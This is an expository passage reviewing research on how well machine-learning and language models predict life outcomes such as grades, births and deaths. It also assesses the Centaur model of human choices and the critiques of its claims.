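Suppose the average grade in the training data is 3.0, and four held-out children have grades of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Predicting 3.0 for all of them gives squared errors that add up to 2.5. A model that predicts 2.9 for the first two and 3.1 for the others has a total of 1.94, so its R² is 1 − 1.94/2.5, or about 0.22. Its predictions are on the correct side of the average for every child, but they miss the lowest and highest grades by 0.9 points.

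The best entries in the Challenge did about that well on grades and material hardship, with an R² of roughly 0.2. On the other four outcomes the best R² was about 0.05, which reduces the typical error by less than 3%. The benchmark was a regression with four variables that an expert had picked: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome (or something close to it) at age 9. It was slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. This is some of the strongest evidence that black-box models often predict little better than simple ones on data about people.

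For every outcome, even the two most different entries had predictions that were closer to each other than the best entry's were to what had happened, so combining entries also hardly helped. When one team predicted badly for a family, every other team usually did too. These families tended to be unusual, such as those who had been through an eviction or whose children had very high or very low grades.

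### The understanding/prediction paradox

By 2020, researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using these data, and many people believed that the articles had produced real understanding. Salganik and colleagues call the conflict between that belief and the poor predictions the *understanding/prediction paradox*. They offer three ways to resolve it:

- Understanding should be measured by the ability to predict, in which case researchers understand the life course poorly.
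- Prediction is the wrong measure, because understanding can also come from careful description or from evidence about causes.
- The existing understanding is correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why lives should be hard to predict. Research on the weather and the stock market, where unpredictability is itself a subject of study, might suggest one.

A real difference in risk may be little help in predicting individual cases, as with the causes of civil war, and this supports the second answer. Suppose half of all families have a 5% chance of eviction and the other half have a 1% chance. Even a researcher who knows which families are in each half can reach an R² of only 0.014 when predicting evictions.

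In *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, Breen and Seltzer linked census and death records for 121,000 American men born in 1910. At age 65, men with a college education could expect to live nearly three years longer than men with only elementary schooling. But the best model, a combination of seven machine-learning methods, explained just 1.3% of the variation in age at death among held-out men. Ages at death within each educational group were spread over more than 25 years, so the gap between the groups is little help in predicting when any one man will die.

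Researchers can, however, use the second answer as an excuse not to test their theories. A theory about groups still makes predictions about groups, and researchers can check, for example, whether a difference between college graduates and others reappears in new data. The Challenge did not test such predictions, but its results do count against any suggestion that knowing the causes of hardship or bad grades lets someone identify which children will experience them.

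### Interviews with forty families

The third answer needs evidence about where the unpredictability comes from. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to 40 of the families and asked about their lives. They focused on children whose grades at 15 were much better or much worse than the winning model predicted.

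They began by splitting the error of any prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

*Irreducible error* is the noise term in Shmueli's formula, which measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical data. *Learning error* is the sum of her bias² and variance terms, which measures the model's error in estimating the average outcome for those people.

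The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. One was events after the last measurement at age 9. Bella (the names are pseudonyms) had a happy, stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and later dropped out. Charles, who attended school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grades that term averaged 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, and they recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

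Other children differed in ways that the survey could have recorded but did not. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents' address got her into a better school. Her average was 3.75, and the model had predicted 3.04. The survey also measured some things too coarsely. When Hennessey was asked at age 9 how close she felt to her mother, she chose the lowest option, "not very close". Their relationship was violent, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's average was 1.25, and the model had predicted 2.71.

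These are explanations after the event, and nobody has tested whether a helpful neighbour or a basement classroom would predict other children's grades. The lead interviewer for each family did not know the child's grades or the prediction, which guards against leading questions but does not test the explanations. The interviews did not produce a short list of missing variables that would have greatly improved the predictions, and this result is more informative than the explanations.

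Bella's case also shows that an outcome can be easy to explain even when it is impossible to predict. Her father's death is a convincing reason for her bad grades, but no model could have used it because the data ended when she was nine, before he died.

Lundberg and colleagues argue that collecting more data would not easily solve the problem. Adding families would reduce only the learning error, while adding variables would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because the number of possible combinations of variables grows so fast. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a linear model would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from the Challenge's 2,121 training families.

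*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to calling prediction error "irreducible". An outcome that is hard to predict from one set of variables may be easy to predict from another, and researchers can never rule out that better knowledge would reduce the error further. Lundberg and colleagues would accept the first point, since they define irreducible error relative to a particular set of variables. But the word can lead readers to mistake a limit of one dataset for a limit on what can be predicted at all. A low score shows only that nobody has yet predicted the outcome well with these data.

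### Hundreds of outcomes

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, and its organisers might have happened to choose difficult ones. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes for the families when the child was 15, including how often the child ate breakfast and the household's income. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models, chose the one that performed best on one part of the data, and scored it on another. Scoring it on the same part would have overstated its accuracy, because a model can come out best partly by luck.

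The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The most predictable outcome was whether the child's caregiver was married to the other biological parent, with an R² of 0.63. Height, weight, skin colour and household income were also above 0.5. Most of these change slowly or follow a regular course, so earlier measurements predict them well. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. Scales that combined several questions did a little better than single questions, as one would expect if some of the random error in the answers cancels out.

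Cantrell and colleagues also measured *skill*, a term they took from weather forecasting:

skill = R² of the best model − R² of a benchmark model.

Their benchmark was a regression on the single variable most strongly linked with the outcome, which the software picked automatically. The median skill was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06.

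Models predicted a few outcomes with much higher skill. The two that Cantrell and colleagues examined were both measures of the child's height, though high skill would be a natural reason to look for hidden structure that only a complex model could find.

| Model | R², height measured by interviewer | R², height reported by child |
|---|---|---|
| Sex only (the benchmark) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Sex and height relative to other children at age 9 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
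| Best complex model | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The complex model's lead of 0.29 over the benchmark disappears once the benchmark accounts for tall nine-year-olds tending to become tall teenagers. Someone who saw only the first and last rows might have proposed an elaborate theory of growth to explain the lead. As with the random forest's lead in predicting civil war, the comparison needed to be checked first. Data leakage made the civil war scores wrong, whereas here the scores were right but the benchmark was too weak.

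The study has a weakness that works against complex models. Before training, the software ranked the variables one at a time by their link with the outcome and kept at most 50. This could have removed variables that matter only in combination with others. Cantrell and colleagues also left out newer methods, such as networks pretrained on many other tables. But participants in the Challenge could handle the variables however they liked, and their best scores were similar to the study's on the outcomes that both predicted. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half the families, and plan to repeat the analysis on the other half once they have settled all their choices.

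### Who will have a child?

A Dutch competition called PreFer (Predicting Fertility) met two objections that defenders of prediction could still raise, that a few thousand American families are too few for machine learning and that six years is a long time to look ahead. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 at the end of 2020 would have a child in the next three years.

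Sivak and colleagues used a survey panel and the national registers. The survey had detailed questions about health, values, relationships and plans, and the outcome was known for 1,382 people in it. The registers record the education, jobs, income, housing and family ties of the whole population, including nearly six million people in the relevant age range. To reduce leakage, the researchers kept members of the same household together when they split the data into training and held-out sets.

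They scored the entries by F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of people predicted to have a child who do have one. *Recall* is the share of people who have a child whom the model identified. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best model for the registers had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, which gives an F1 of 0.59. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because only 15% of people in the registers had a child, so predicting that nobody would have one is right 85% of the time. That prediction has an F1 of zero because it identifies none of the births.

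| Model | Data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic benchmark | Registers | 0.19 |
| Transformer trained on life histories | Registers | 0.57 |
| Language model | Registers | 0.57 |
| Best model (decision trees) | Registers | 0.59 |
| Demographic benchmark | Survey | 0.25 |
| Stated intentions only | Survey | 0.64 |
| Best model (decision trees) | Survey | 0.76 |

The demographic benchmark is a logistic regression on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. Sivak and colleagues point out that the best models scored three times as high, but this comparison overstates the models' advantage. Predicting a birth for everyone gives an F1 of 0.26 on the registers and 0.36 on the survey, which also beats the benchmark. The benchmark scored low because it predicted a birth only when the probability was above 50%, which is rare, whereas several teams had chosen the threshold that gave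 them the best F1. The benchmark for the registers ranked people reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.79.

The benchmark based on intentions is more demanding. It uses only people's 2020 answers about whether they expected more children and how soon, and 62% of the survey entries failed to beat it. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the best model without any questions about intentions, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. They conclude that other variables cannot make up for the loss. Yet intentions alone also scored about 0.65, so the other variables are evidently informative too, though much of their information overlaps with intentions. All these figures are uncertain because the survey's held-out data included only 395 people. For example, the 95% interval for the 0.65 is 0.54 to 0.73.

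Intentions are an example of a variable that predicts well but explains little. Someone who plans to have a baby next year is more likely to have one, but that doesn't explain why some people want children and others don't. Sivak and colleagues suggest that stated intentions sum up influences nobody has measured directly, such as how people weigh the drawbacks and rewards of parenthood. Recent violence is similar in that it helps forecast war but explains little about why wars happen.

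### Comparing the survey with the registers

In the table, the small survey scores 0.76 and the register of millions scores 0.59. Part of that difference comes from the share of people who had a child, which was 22% in the survey and 15% in the registers. The survey's share was too high because of how the organisers handled people who left the panel early. They kept those who had already reported a new baby, because the outcome was known, and left out the rest, who might still have had a baby later.

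A model's F1 score rises with the share of people who have a child, even when the model is no better at predicting births. For example, a model might identify 66% of the people who have a child and wrongly predict a birth for 5% of the rest. Its F1 would be 0.72 if 220 of 1,000 people had a child, but 0.68 if only 150 did.

Sivak and colleagues corrected for this by first using the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the survey's training data, which lowered the best survey model's score to 0.68. They then removed some births from the held-out survey data to match the 15%, which lowered it to 0.63. When they ran both models on the same held-out survey members, the survey model had the smaller squared error, 0.09 against 0.12. The survey's advantage therefore holds for these people but is much smaller than it first appeared. Some of it may come from training and testing on members of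 the same panel, who may differ from the wider population.

More people would not help much. The register model improved very little after about 100,000 training cases, and the survey model after about 1,000.

### A ceiling from biology

Births have one great advantage for a study of predictability. Medical research has measured some of the chance involved in having a child, so Sivak and colleagues could estimate how well a model would do if that were the only thing it didn't know. They simulated it as follows:

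1. Draw artificial people from the real women in the survey, keeping their age, partnership and intentions.
2. Give each one a random monthly chance of conceiving, which declines with age, and a random age at which she becomes infertile.
3. Let everyone who has a partner and wants a child within three years try every month. Chance decides when she conceives and whether the pregnancy ends in a birth.
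4. Give nobody else a child, except for a certain number of births from failed contraception, assigned at random among people with partners.
5. Train a logistic regression on age, partnership and intentions in one part of this artificial population, and calculate its F1 on the rest.

The ceiling depends on what share of births come from failed contraception. If the share is 1%, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it is 17%, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings are 0.86 and 0.88.

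Some arithmetic shows why they are so high. A couple who start trying in January 2021 have about 27 months to conceive if the baby is to be born by the end of 2023. If they have a 15% chance each month of a conception that leads to a birth, the chance that they fail every month is 0.85 to the power of 27, or about 1%. With a 5% chance each month, it is 25%. Over three years, then, luck in the timing of conception matters mostly for couples who find it hard to conceive.

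In the survey, the best model fell 0.24 short of a perfect F1. Simulated chance accounts for between 0.06 and 0.14 of that shortfall, depending on the assumption about contraception. On the registers, the shortfall was 0.41, and simulated chance accounts for at most 0.12 of it. The biology in the simulation therefore cannot explain all of the errors, although the survey is small and the uncertainty range for its best score (0.68 to 0.83) slightly overlaps the range for its lowest ceiling (0.81 to 0.92).

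The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, write that a large gap between the ceiling and the best algorithm is usually taken as a sign that prediction could improve significantly. That reading assumes that the ceiling accounts for all the chance involved. But the simulated people never change their minds, split up, lose a job or put off trying, and their partners always agree with them. Real people do change their plans, lose jobs and disagree with their partners, often unpredictably, and each of these possibilities would lower the ceiling. Sivak and colleagues therefore call their estimate conservative.

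The ceiling could also be too low, because the simulation treats differences in fertility between women of the same age as pure luck, and medical tests or genetic data might predict some of them. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much better a model could become. It shows only that something besides the simulated biology limits the predictions, which could be missing data, poor methods or other kinds of chance.

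*Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026), an earlier summary of the competition, suggested that the modest accuracy "may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". The fuller paper does not support such a broad conclusion, because its simulation leaves most of the register model's errors unexplained.

### Models that predict better

Some researchers think the Fragile Families result was too pessimistic. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) built a transformer called life2vec from the registers of Denmark's six million inhabitants. It treats a life as a text in which each diagnosis, job or change of address is a sentence. Given records from 2008 to 2015, it predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews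 correlation coefficient, where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, and did 11% better than the rival models. Savcisens and colleagues concluded that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with detailed enough data.

The result is consistent with the Challenge's because life2vec predicted a different outcome, over the period immediately after its data ended, and had each person's recent diagnoses. Breen and Seltzer's model also predicted death, but from social characteristics recorded around age 30, at least 35 years before any of the men died. How predictable death is depends on the data available to the model and how far ahead it predicts. A score of 0.41 is also far below 1. A similar transformer that a PreFer team used to predict births did slightly worse than decision trees, although it lacked the medical records that life2vec had used.

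Language models offer another route, because their training has already captured something about how jobs, illnesses and families go together. Cruijff, the language model in PreFer, used a written summary of each person's life, which its developers call a "book of life". *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* (Satish, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cruijff beat a simple demographic benchmark and improved when the books included predictions from a model based on decision trees. The improvement suggests that the tree-based model had captured patterns in the data that the language model had not.

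The most impressive gain comes from *LifeSentence*, in which Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on the histories of about 65,000 members of a German survey panel. They cut off each history at a random point and had the model predict the next event and the person's age when it happened.

| Model | Right event | Right event and right age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
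| XGBoost (decision trees) | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |

The abstract reports a threefold improvement over the best rivals in the second column, but LifeSentence's score there is 2.4 times XGBoost's. Nearly all of the gain comes from predicting when events happen, and LifeSentence was only 3.4 percentage points better at predicting what would happen next. The task is also easier than the Challenge in one way, because some events follow almost automatically from others, as the end of military service nearly always follows its start. Still, more than doubling a strong rival's score is evidence against the view that methods no longer matter.

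The lives that LifeSentence generates reproduce well-known patterns, such as the gender wage gap and the fall in women's earnings after they have children. Liu and colleagues make the bolder claim that the model recovered these patterns from the sequences of events alone. But it had already been trained on a vast amount of text when it was given the panel, and that text very probably discussed both patterns, so the experiment cannot show where it learned them. Liu and colleagues also recommend the model for exploring what might have happened in a life. But when someone changes one event and the model completes the biography, the result shows only what usually goes with that event, not what the event would cause, as with asthma in the pneumonia data.

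### Theory, data, methods or chance

Weak methods have the least evidence of the possible reasons for poor predictions. In the Challenge and in PreFer, very different techniques scored similarly and failed on many of the same people. In the PreFer registers, all five of the best models missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. LifeSentence is the main exception, and its advantage is in predicting when events happen. But similar scores could also mean that all the methods share a weakness, and the secure computers that held the Dutch registers limited what the teams could try. One team abandoned a neural network designed to use the population's family and work ties, and instead chose features of those ties by hand.

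There is better evidence that the data are inadequate. Asking people about their plans improved the predictions more than switching from decision trees to a transformer did. When Sivak and colleagues gave the best survey model the predictions of the best register model, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data, so each source had information the other lacked. Neither source included genetic data, and the registers had no medical records.

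The scores are less informative about theory. In PreFer's survey, the winning team used theory to select 86 variables and reached 0.76, while a model given all the variables from 2017 to 2020 reached 0.71. The difference is within the margin of error, but it gives no reason to think demographers had been studying the wrong influences. A theory can identify the right influences and still predict individual outcomes badly if each influence is small.

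Chance certainly plays a part, and Sivak and colleagues have quantified some of it for births. How much of the rest is chance remains unknown, and the share probably differs between a child's grades, a birth and a death. Researchers can narrow it down by changing one thing at a time. The Dutch registers are updated continually, so the organisers can set the same task for later years, add health records or genetic data, and see how much the score changes. If it rises towards the ceiling, the earlier failures were largely due to inadequate measurement. If several such attempts don't raise it, the case for chance is stronger, though they can't prove it.

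## Centaur, a model that predicts human choices

Psychology experiments avoid some of the difficulties of predicting how lives turn out. Participants usually respond within seconds, experimenters know what each one has seen, and one person may make hundreds of choices in a session. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their team at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, trained a language model called Centaur on records of such choices. Given a description of an experiment in words, Centaur predicts what people will do. It predicted better than psychologists' models in almost every comparison. Its developers see it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, while some critics say it explains nothing about how people think.

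### Building Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 published experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text. A typical session starts with instructions to choose between two slot machines, B and C, then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and so on. In other experiments, people memorise digits, learn to forecast the weather from tarot cards, or pick the odd one out of three objects.

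The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, which means that they trained it further on this narrower material. They left Llama's own weights alone and added a small correction to each layer:

output = X·W + α·X·L1·L2

Here X is the layer's input, W is the table of original weights, and α sets the size of the correction. Training adjusts only L1 and L2. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W would hold 64 million numbers, while L1 and L2 together would hold 128,000, because each is eight numbers wide. Across the whole network, the added weights came to 0.15% of Llama's parameters. Only errors on the participants' choices counted in training, so Centaur learned to predict what people did, not how experimenters word their instructions. Training took about five days on a single chip.

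### Scores against existing models

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored models by averaging −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. Lower scores are better. A model that gives the actual choice a probability of 90% scores 0.11, and one that gives it 50% scores 0.69.

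Centaur's developers compared it with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive models, each designed for particular kinds of task. One is based on prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Others describe how people update the value they assign to an option after each reward.

The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One replaced the spaceships in a Psych-101 task with magic carpets. Another added a third slot machine to a game that had only two in Psych-101, and another used logic problems based on a law school admission test.

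| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to always giving the participant's actual choice a probability of 64%, and a score of 0.56 to a probability of 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that compared them. It also beat Llama on five of six further kinds of new experiment, which included moral dilemmas and economic games, and the difference on the sixth was not statistically significant. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for other purposes predicted people's choices no better than the original, so the improvement came from the human data and not from fine-tuning in general.

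These are good tests of whether Centaur stays accurate under a distribution shift, but they are less good for comparing it with the cognitive models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately, whereas here each cognitive model had one set of parameters for everybody. Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices in the session to infer that the person was, say, unusually cautious, while the cognitive models could not adjust their parameters to each participant.

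Another weakness is that the cognitive model in the slot-machine test used parameters fitted to the two-machine game. Its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 for guessing among three machines at random. A psychologist studying the three-machine game would have refitted the model first. Centaur's lead of 0.56 is therefore some evidence of how well it transfers to a new game, but little evidence of how well a theory of that game could predict choices.

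### What the developers claimed

The 2024 preprint introduced Centaur as the first foundation model of human cognition, but the version published in *Nature* dropped the word "first". *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) says the developers originally claimed to have the first true unified model of human cognition and tempered this on publication. The published paper still describes Centaur as able to predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words, and claims "tremendous potential" for guiding theories of the mind. But it leaves turning the model into a unified theory to future research.

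The research centre went further than the paper in a press release, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The centre said that psychologists' models had been able either to explain transparently how people think or to predict reliably what they do, and that Centaur does both. Centaur's predictions support the claim about prediction, but the model itself is a black box. The team did use it to improve a readable theory of one kind of choice.

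### Predicting from earlier choices

Many participants have habits that have little to do with the task. Suppose someone presses the same key as last time on 80% of trials. A model that always gives a repeat a probability of 80% will score

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

without knowing whether the keys stand for slot machines, lotteries or anything else.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the history of choices. They separated this history from the information about the task. Centaur outperformed cognitive models even when the text contained no task information, but did worse than those models on some tasks when the history was missing.

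Binz and colleagues had found something similar in two experiments, one on risky choices and one on choices between a reward now and a reward later. For each, they estimated a noise ceiling, the best score that anyone could expect given how inconsistent people are. Centaur beat the ceiling. They explain that it can use patterns across trials, which the usual ceiling calculation ignores. When they had Centaur predict each choice without the rest of the session, it only matched the cognitive models, so its whole lead over them in these experiments depended on that context.

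Centaur can fairly use a person's earlier choices in a session to predict the next one. A psychologist who had watched somebody refuse ten gambles would also expect a refusal on the eleventh. But a history of choices can reveal either a stable attitude to risk, which a theory of risky choice ought to include, or just a habit of alternating between two keys, and the score does not distinguish between them.

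Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text more drastically. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and tested it in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the account of what happened on each trial.
- They removed everything except the sequence of keys that the participant pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text said.

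Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the misleading ones. It beat them on two tasks when given only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The result with the keys alone is the most informative, but it counts against the cognitive models as much as against Centaur. On two tasks, those models predicted choices less accurately than a model given only a person's previous key presses, even though they had information about the rewards and options. If a theory of choice does no better than that, either its parameters fit the individual badly or habits affect people's choices more than the theory assumes.

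The misleading instructions are weaker evidence. Liu and Ding reason that a model that understood them would have predicted J every time. But Centaur is meant to predict what the participant does, and the text went on to show a participant pressing other keys. A person asked to guess the next key would soon ignore the instructions too. A fairer test would give strange instructions to real participants and check whether Centaur predicts their responses.

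Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it does use the description of the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made this point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* He thought that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the wider programme. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions about the findings by the time it published the article.

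The developers' paper reports that Centaur predicted well in experiments that were not in its training data, so it was not simply memorising. It could still have been using a shortcut. If people repeat and alternate their choices in much the same way whatever the experiment, a model that has learned those habits will do well on new experiments too.

### Acting without a person to follow

Predicting the next choice is easier than producing a whole session. In a game with two slot machines, machine 1 might usually pay out for the first 50 rounds and machine 2 for the last 50. A participant might stay with machine 1 until round 55, then notice the change and switch for good. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right on 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, but it would never switch machines if it played the game by itself.

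Namazova and colleagues therefore tested Centaur in both ways on three tasks. In one setting it predicted each choice from the participant's real history, and in the other it received its own earlier choices and their results.

One was a game like the example above, with payout chances of 80% and 20% that swapped halfway. Centaur predicted the choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted less clearly and behaved less like a learner than Llama. In some runs it kept choosing the original machine after the swap. The choices in this test came from a simple simulated learner, not people, so the comparison with human behaviour is indirect.

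The second was the horizon task, which is in Psych-101. The experimenter dictates a participant's first four choices between slot machines, and the participant then gets either one free choice or six. People with six are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted these choices about as well as the specialised model did. When Centaur made its own choices, it was no more willing to try the less familiar machine with six free choices than with one, and its choices did not improve over the six as people's did.

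The last was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not been trained on. Participants sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, that changes without warning. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and also behaved more like people. Centaur made many more mistakes than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

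Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur alone on the horizon task and judged its behaviour humanlike. It earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8, a difference within the three-point margin the team had set for calling them equivalent. It also showed a similar level of deliberate exploration. Similar earnings can come from different choices, so the scores are compatible with the later test. The exploration finding is harder to reconcile with that test, and the two groups used different measures. Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for advice on using and evaluating Centaur, so they are less likely to have made a simple mistake in running it.

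The missing horizon effect matters more than an ordinary error because the experiment was designed to reveal it. The experimenter decides how many free choices a participant gets, so the effect is the result of an intervention. A model can correctly predict each next choice from the participant's history and still fail to capture how behavior changes when the experimenter changes that number.

### Models that could fit anything

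Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody had given Centaur severe tests, which a wrong model would probably fail, so they ran some. According to news coverage quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. It also produced response times of one millisecond when prompted to.

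The memory test is more informative than the response times. Psych-101 includes digit-span experiments, so Centaur had trained on examples of people's limited recall, but what it learned about that limit did not carry over to much longer lists. A language model can look back at every digit in its input, so it has to imitate forgetting. Centaur writes a response time the same way it writes any other text, so an answer of one millisecond shows that it will follow an absurd prompt, not that it processed anything that fast.

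The developers claimed that Centaur could simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. That includes an experiment with a list of 256 digits, so the test is fair even though it is far from the model's training data.

Orr and colleagues make the more basic objection that Centaur doesn't rule things out as a theory does. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. But a transformer trained on data from imaginary people with those traits would probably learn to predict them as well as it predicts real people. Orr and colleagues also ask what psychologists would have had to give up if Centaur had failed. It might have been the data, the fine-tuning method, the transformer design or any of the 70 billion parameters. They conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong", the physicist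 Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for an idea that cannot be tested.

This is right about the method but goes too far about the trained model. Centaur makes definite predictions, and other researchers have shown some of them to be false. But those failures aren't connected to any idea about the mind. If prospect theory predicts badly, researchers can ask whether people weigh losses as heavily as it assumes, whereas Centaur's recall of 256 digits doesn't suggest a correction to any theory of human memory.

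Fine-tuning adjusted only about 105 million of Centaur's parameters, or ten for each choice in the data, and its scores on new participants show that it did more than memorise. This weakens Orr and colleagues' objection that a model with about 7,000 parameters for every choice could have fitted almost anything. They have a stronger objection to the choice of rival models, which left out Soar and ACT-R, long-established computer models that try to account for memory, learning and decisions with one set of mechanisms. These are the obvious competitors, because Centaur's developers present it as a step towards a unified theory.

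In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) study the same issue experimentally. LAPITHS is their framework for judging claims that a language model resembles the mind. They used the two-step task, in which a participant picks a spaceship, lands on a planet and asks an alien for treasure. Psychologists use it to distinguish planning ahead from repeating whatever was last rewarded. Other language models that had not been trained on the task, but could consult a description of its structure, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

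Da Pelo and colleagues also found that models without the fine-tuning could closely match human brain activity. This weakens another of the developers' arguments, that fine-tuning had made Centaur's internal representations more like human brain activity. The gain was also small in some cases, such as an increase of 0.007 in the correlation for people reading sentences in a scanner.

They criticize what they call the *ascription fallacy*, which is crediting a machine with the same inner process as a person because it produces the same output. A statistically insignificant difference between two models does not prove that they are equally good, and two-step choices are only one of many kinds of choice. But if differently trained systems fit the same behaviour about equally well, as in Breiman's Rashomon effect, the fit can't show which of them works like a mind, if any does.

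### Prediction, rationale and explanation

Some language models predict a choice and also write out reasons for it. Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers conflate three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the decision | Accurate predictions for new people or new tasks | Why people chose as they did |
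| The model produces a plausible rationale | Readers or experts find it coherent and consistent with psychology | Whether the rationale describes what led to the choice |
| The model explains the decision | A test of one stated cause that a mere predictor with a talent for writing reasons would fail | Whether the same cause operates in other tasks and populations |

An invented example shows why prediction and a good rationale are not enough. Someone can take a gamble with an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, or decline and keep what they have. Most people, let us suppose, decline. There are at least three possible reasons:

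- *Loss aversion.* A loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −45.
- *Attention.* People look longer at the worse outcome and give it two-thirds of the weight. The gamble is worth 110/3 − 2 × 100/3 = −30.
- *A simple rule.* People choose whichever option has the less bad worst outcome, and do no sums at all.

A model that gives declining the gamble a probability of 90% has predicted well whichever of the three accounts is right. It could also write that losing $100 would hurt more than winning $110 would please, but it could write an equally convincing paragraph about attention or about playing safe. To find out which account is right, a researcher has to change the gamble so that the accounts predict different choices.

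| Choice | Loss aversion | Attention | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $110 or lose $100 | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Win $300 or lose $100 | Accept | Accept | Decline |
| Win $110 or lose $100, with a display that draws the eye to the win | Decline | Accept | Decline |
| Win $210 or nothing, against a certain $100 | Accept | Decline | Decline |

The last row adds $100 to every outcome, so nobody can lose money. Loss aversion then can't explain a preference for the safe option, provided that people compare the outcomes with zero and not with the certain $100. The attention account and the simple rule still predict that preference. Recording people's eye movements would also help, because the attention account is wrong if they look at both outcomes equally.

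Wang asks for the same kind of evidence. Anyone who claims that a model explains a decision should name the cause, show that a system that only predicts and narrates would fail the test, use measurements suited to that cause, and limit the claim to the tasks and people studied. If loss aversion passed the tests in the table, it would explain only the choices in these gambles, not decisions in general. Binz and colleagues scored Centaur on how well it predicted people's choices, so by this standard their results support only the claim that it predicts them.

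Some reply that people are no better at explaining their own choices. Wang cites an experiment in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of a choice, and participants gave convincing reasons for something they had not chosen. But psychologists already treat what people say about their own motives as needing to be checked, so the comparison is a reason to check language models' accounts too. Others hold that a rationale is good enough if it helps somebody understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts this standard for communicating with users, but not for scientific claims about what caused a choice.

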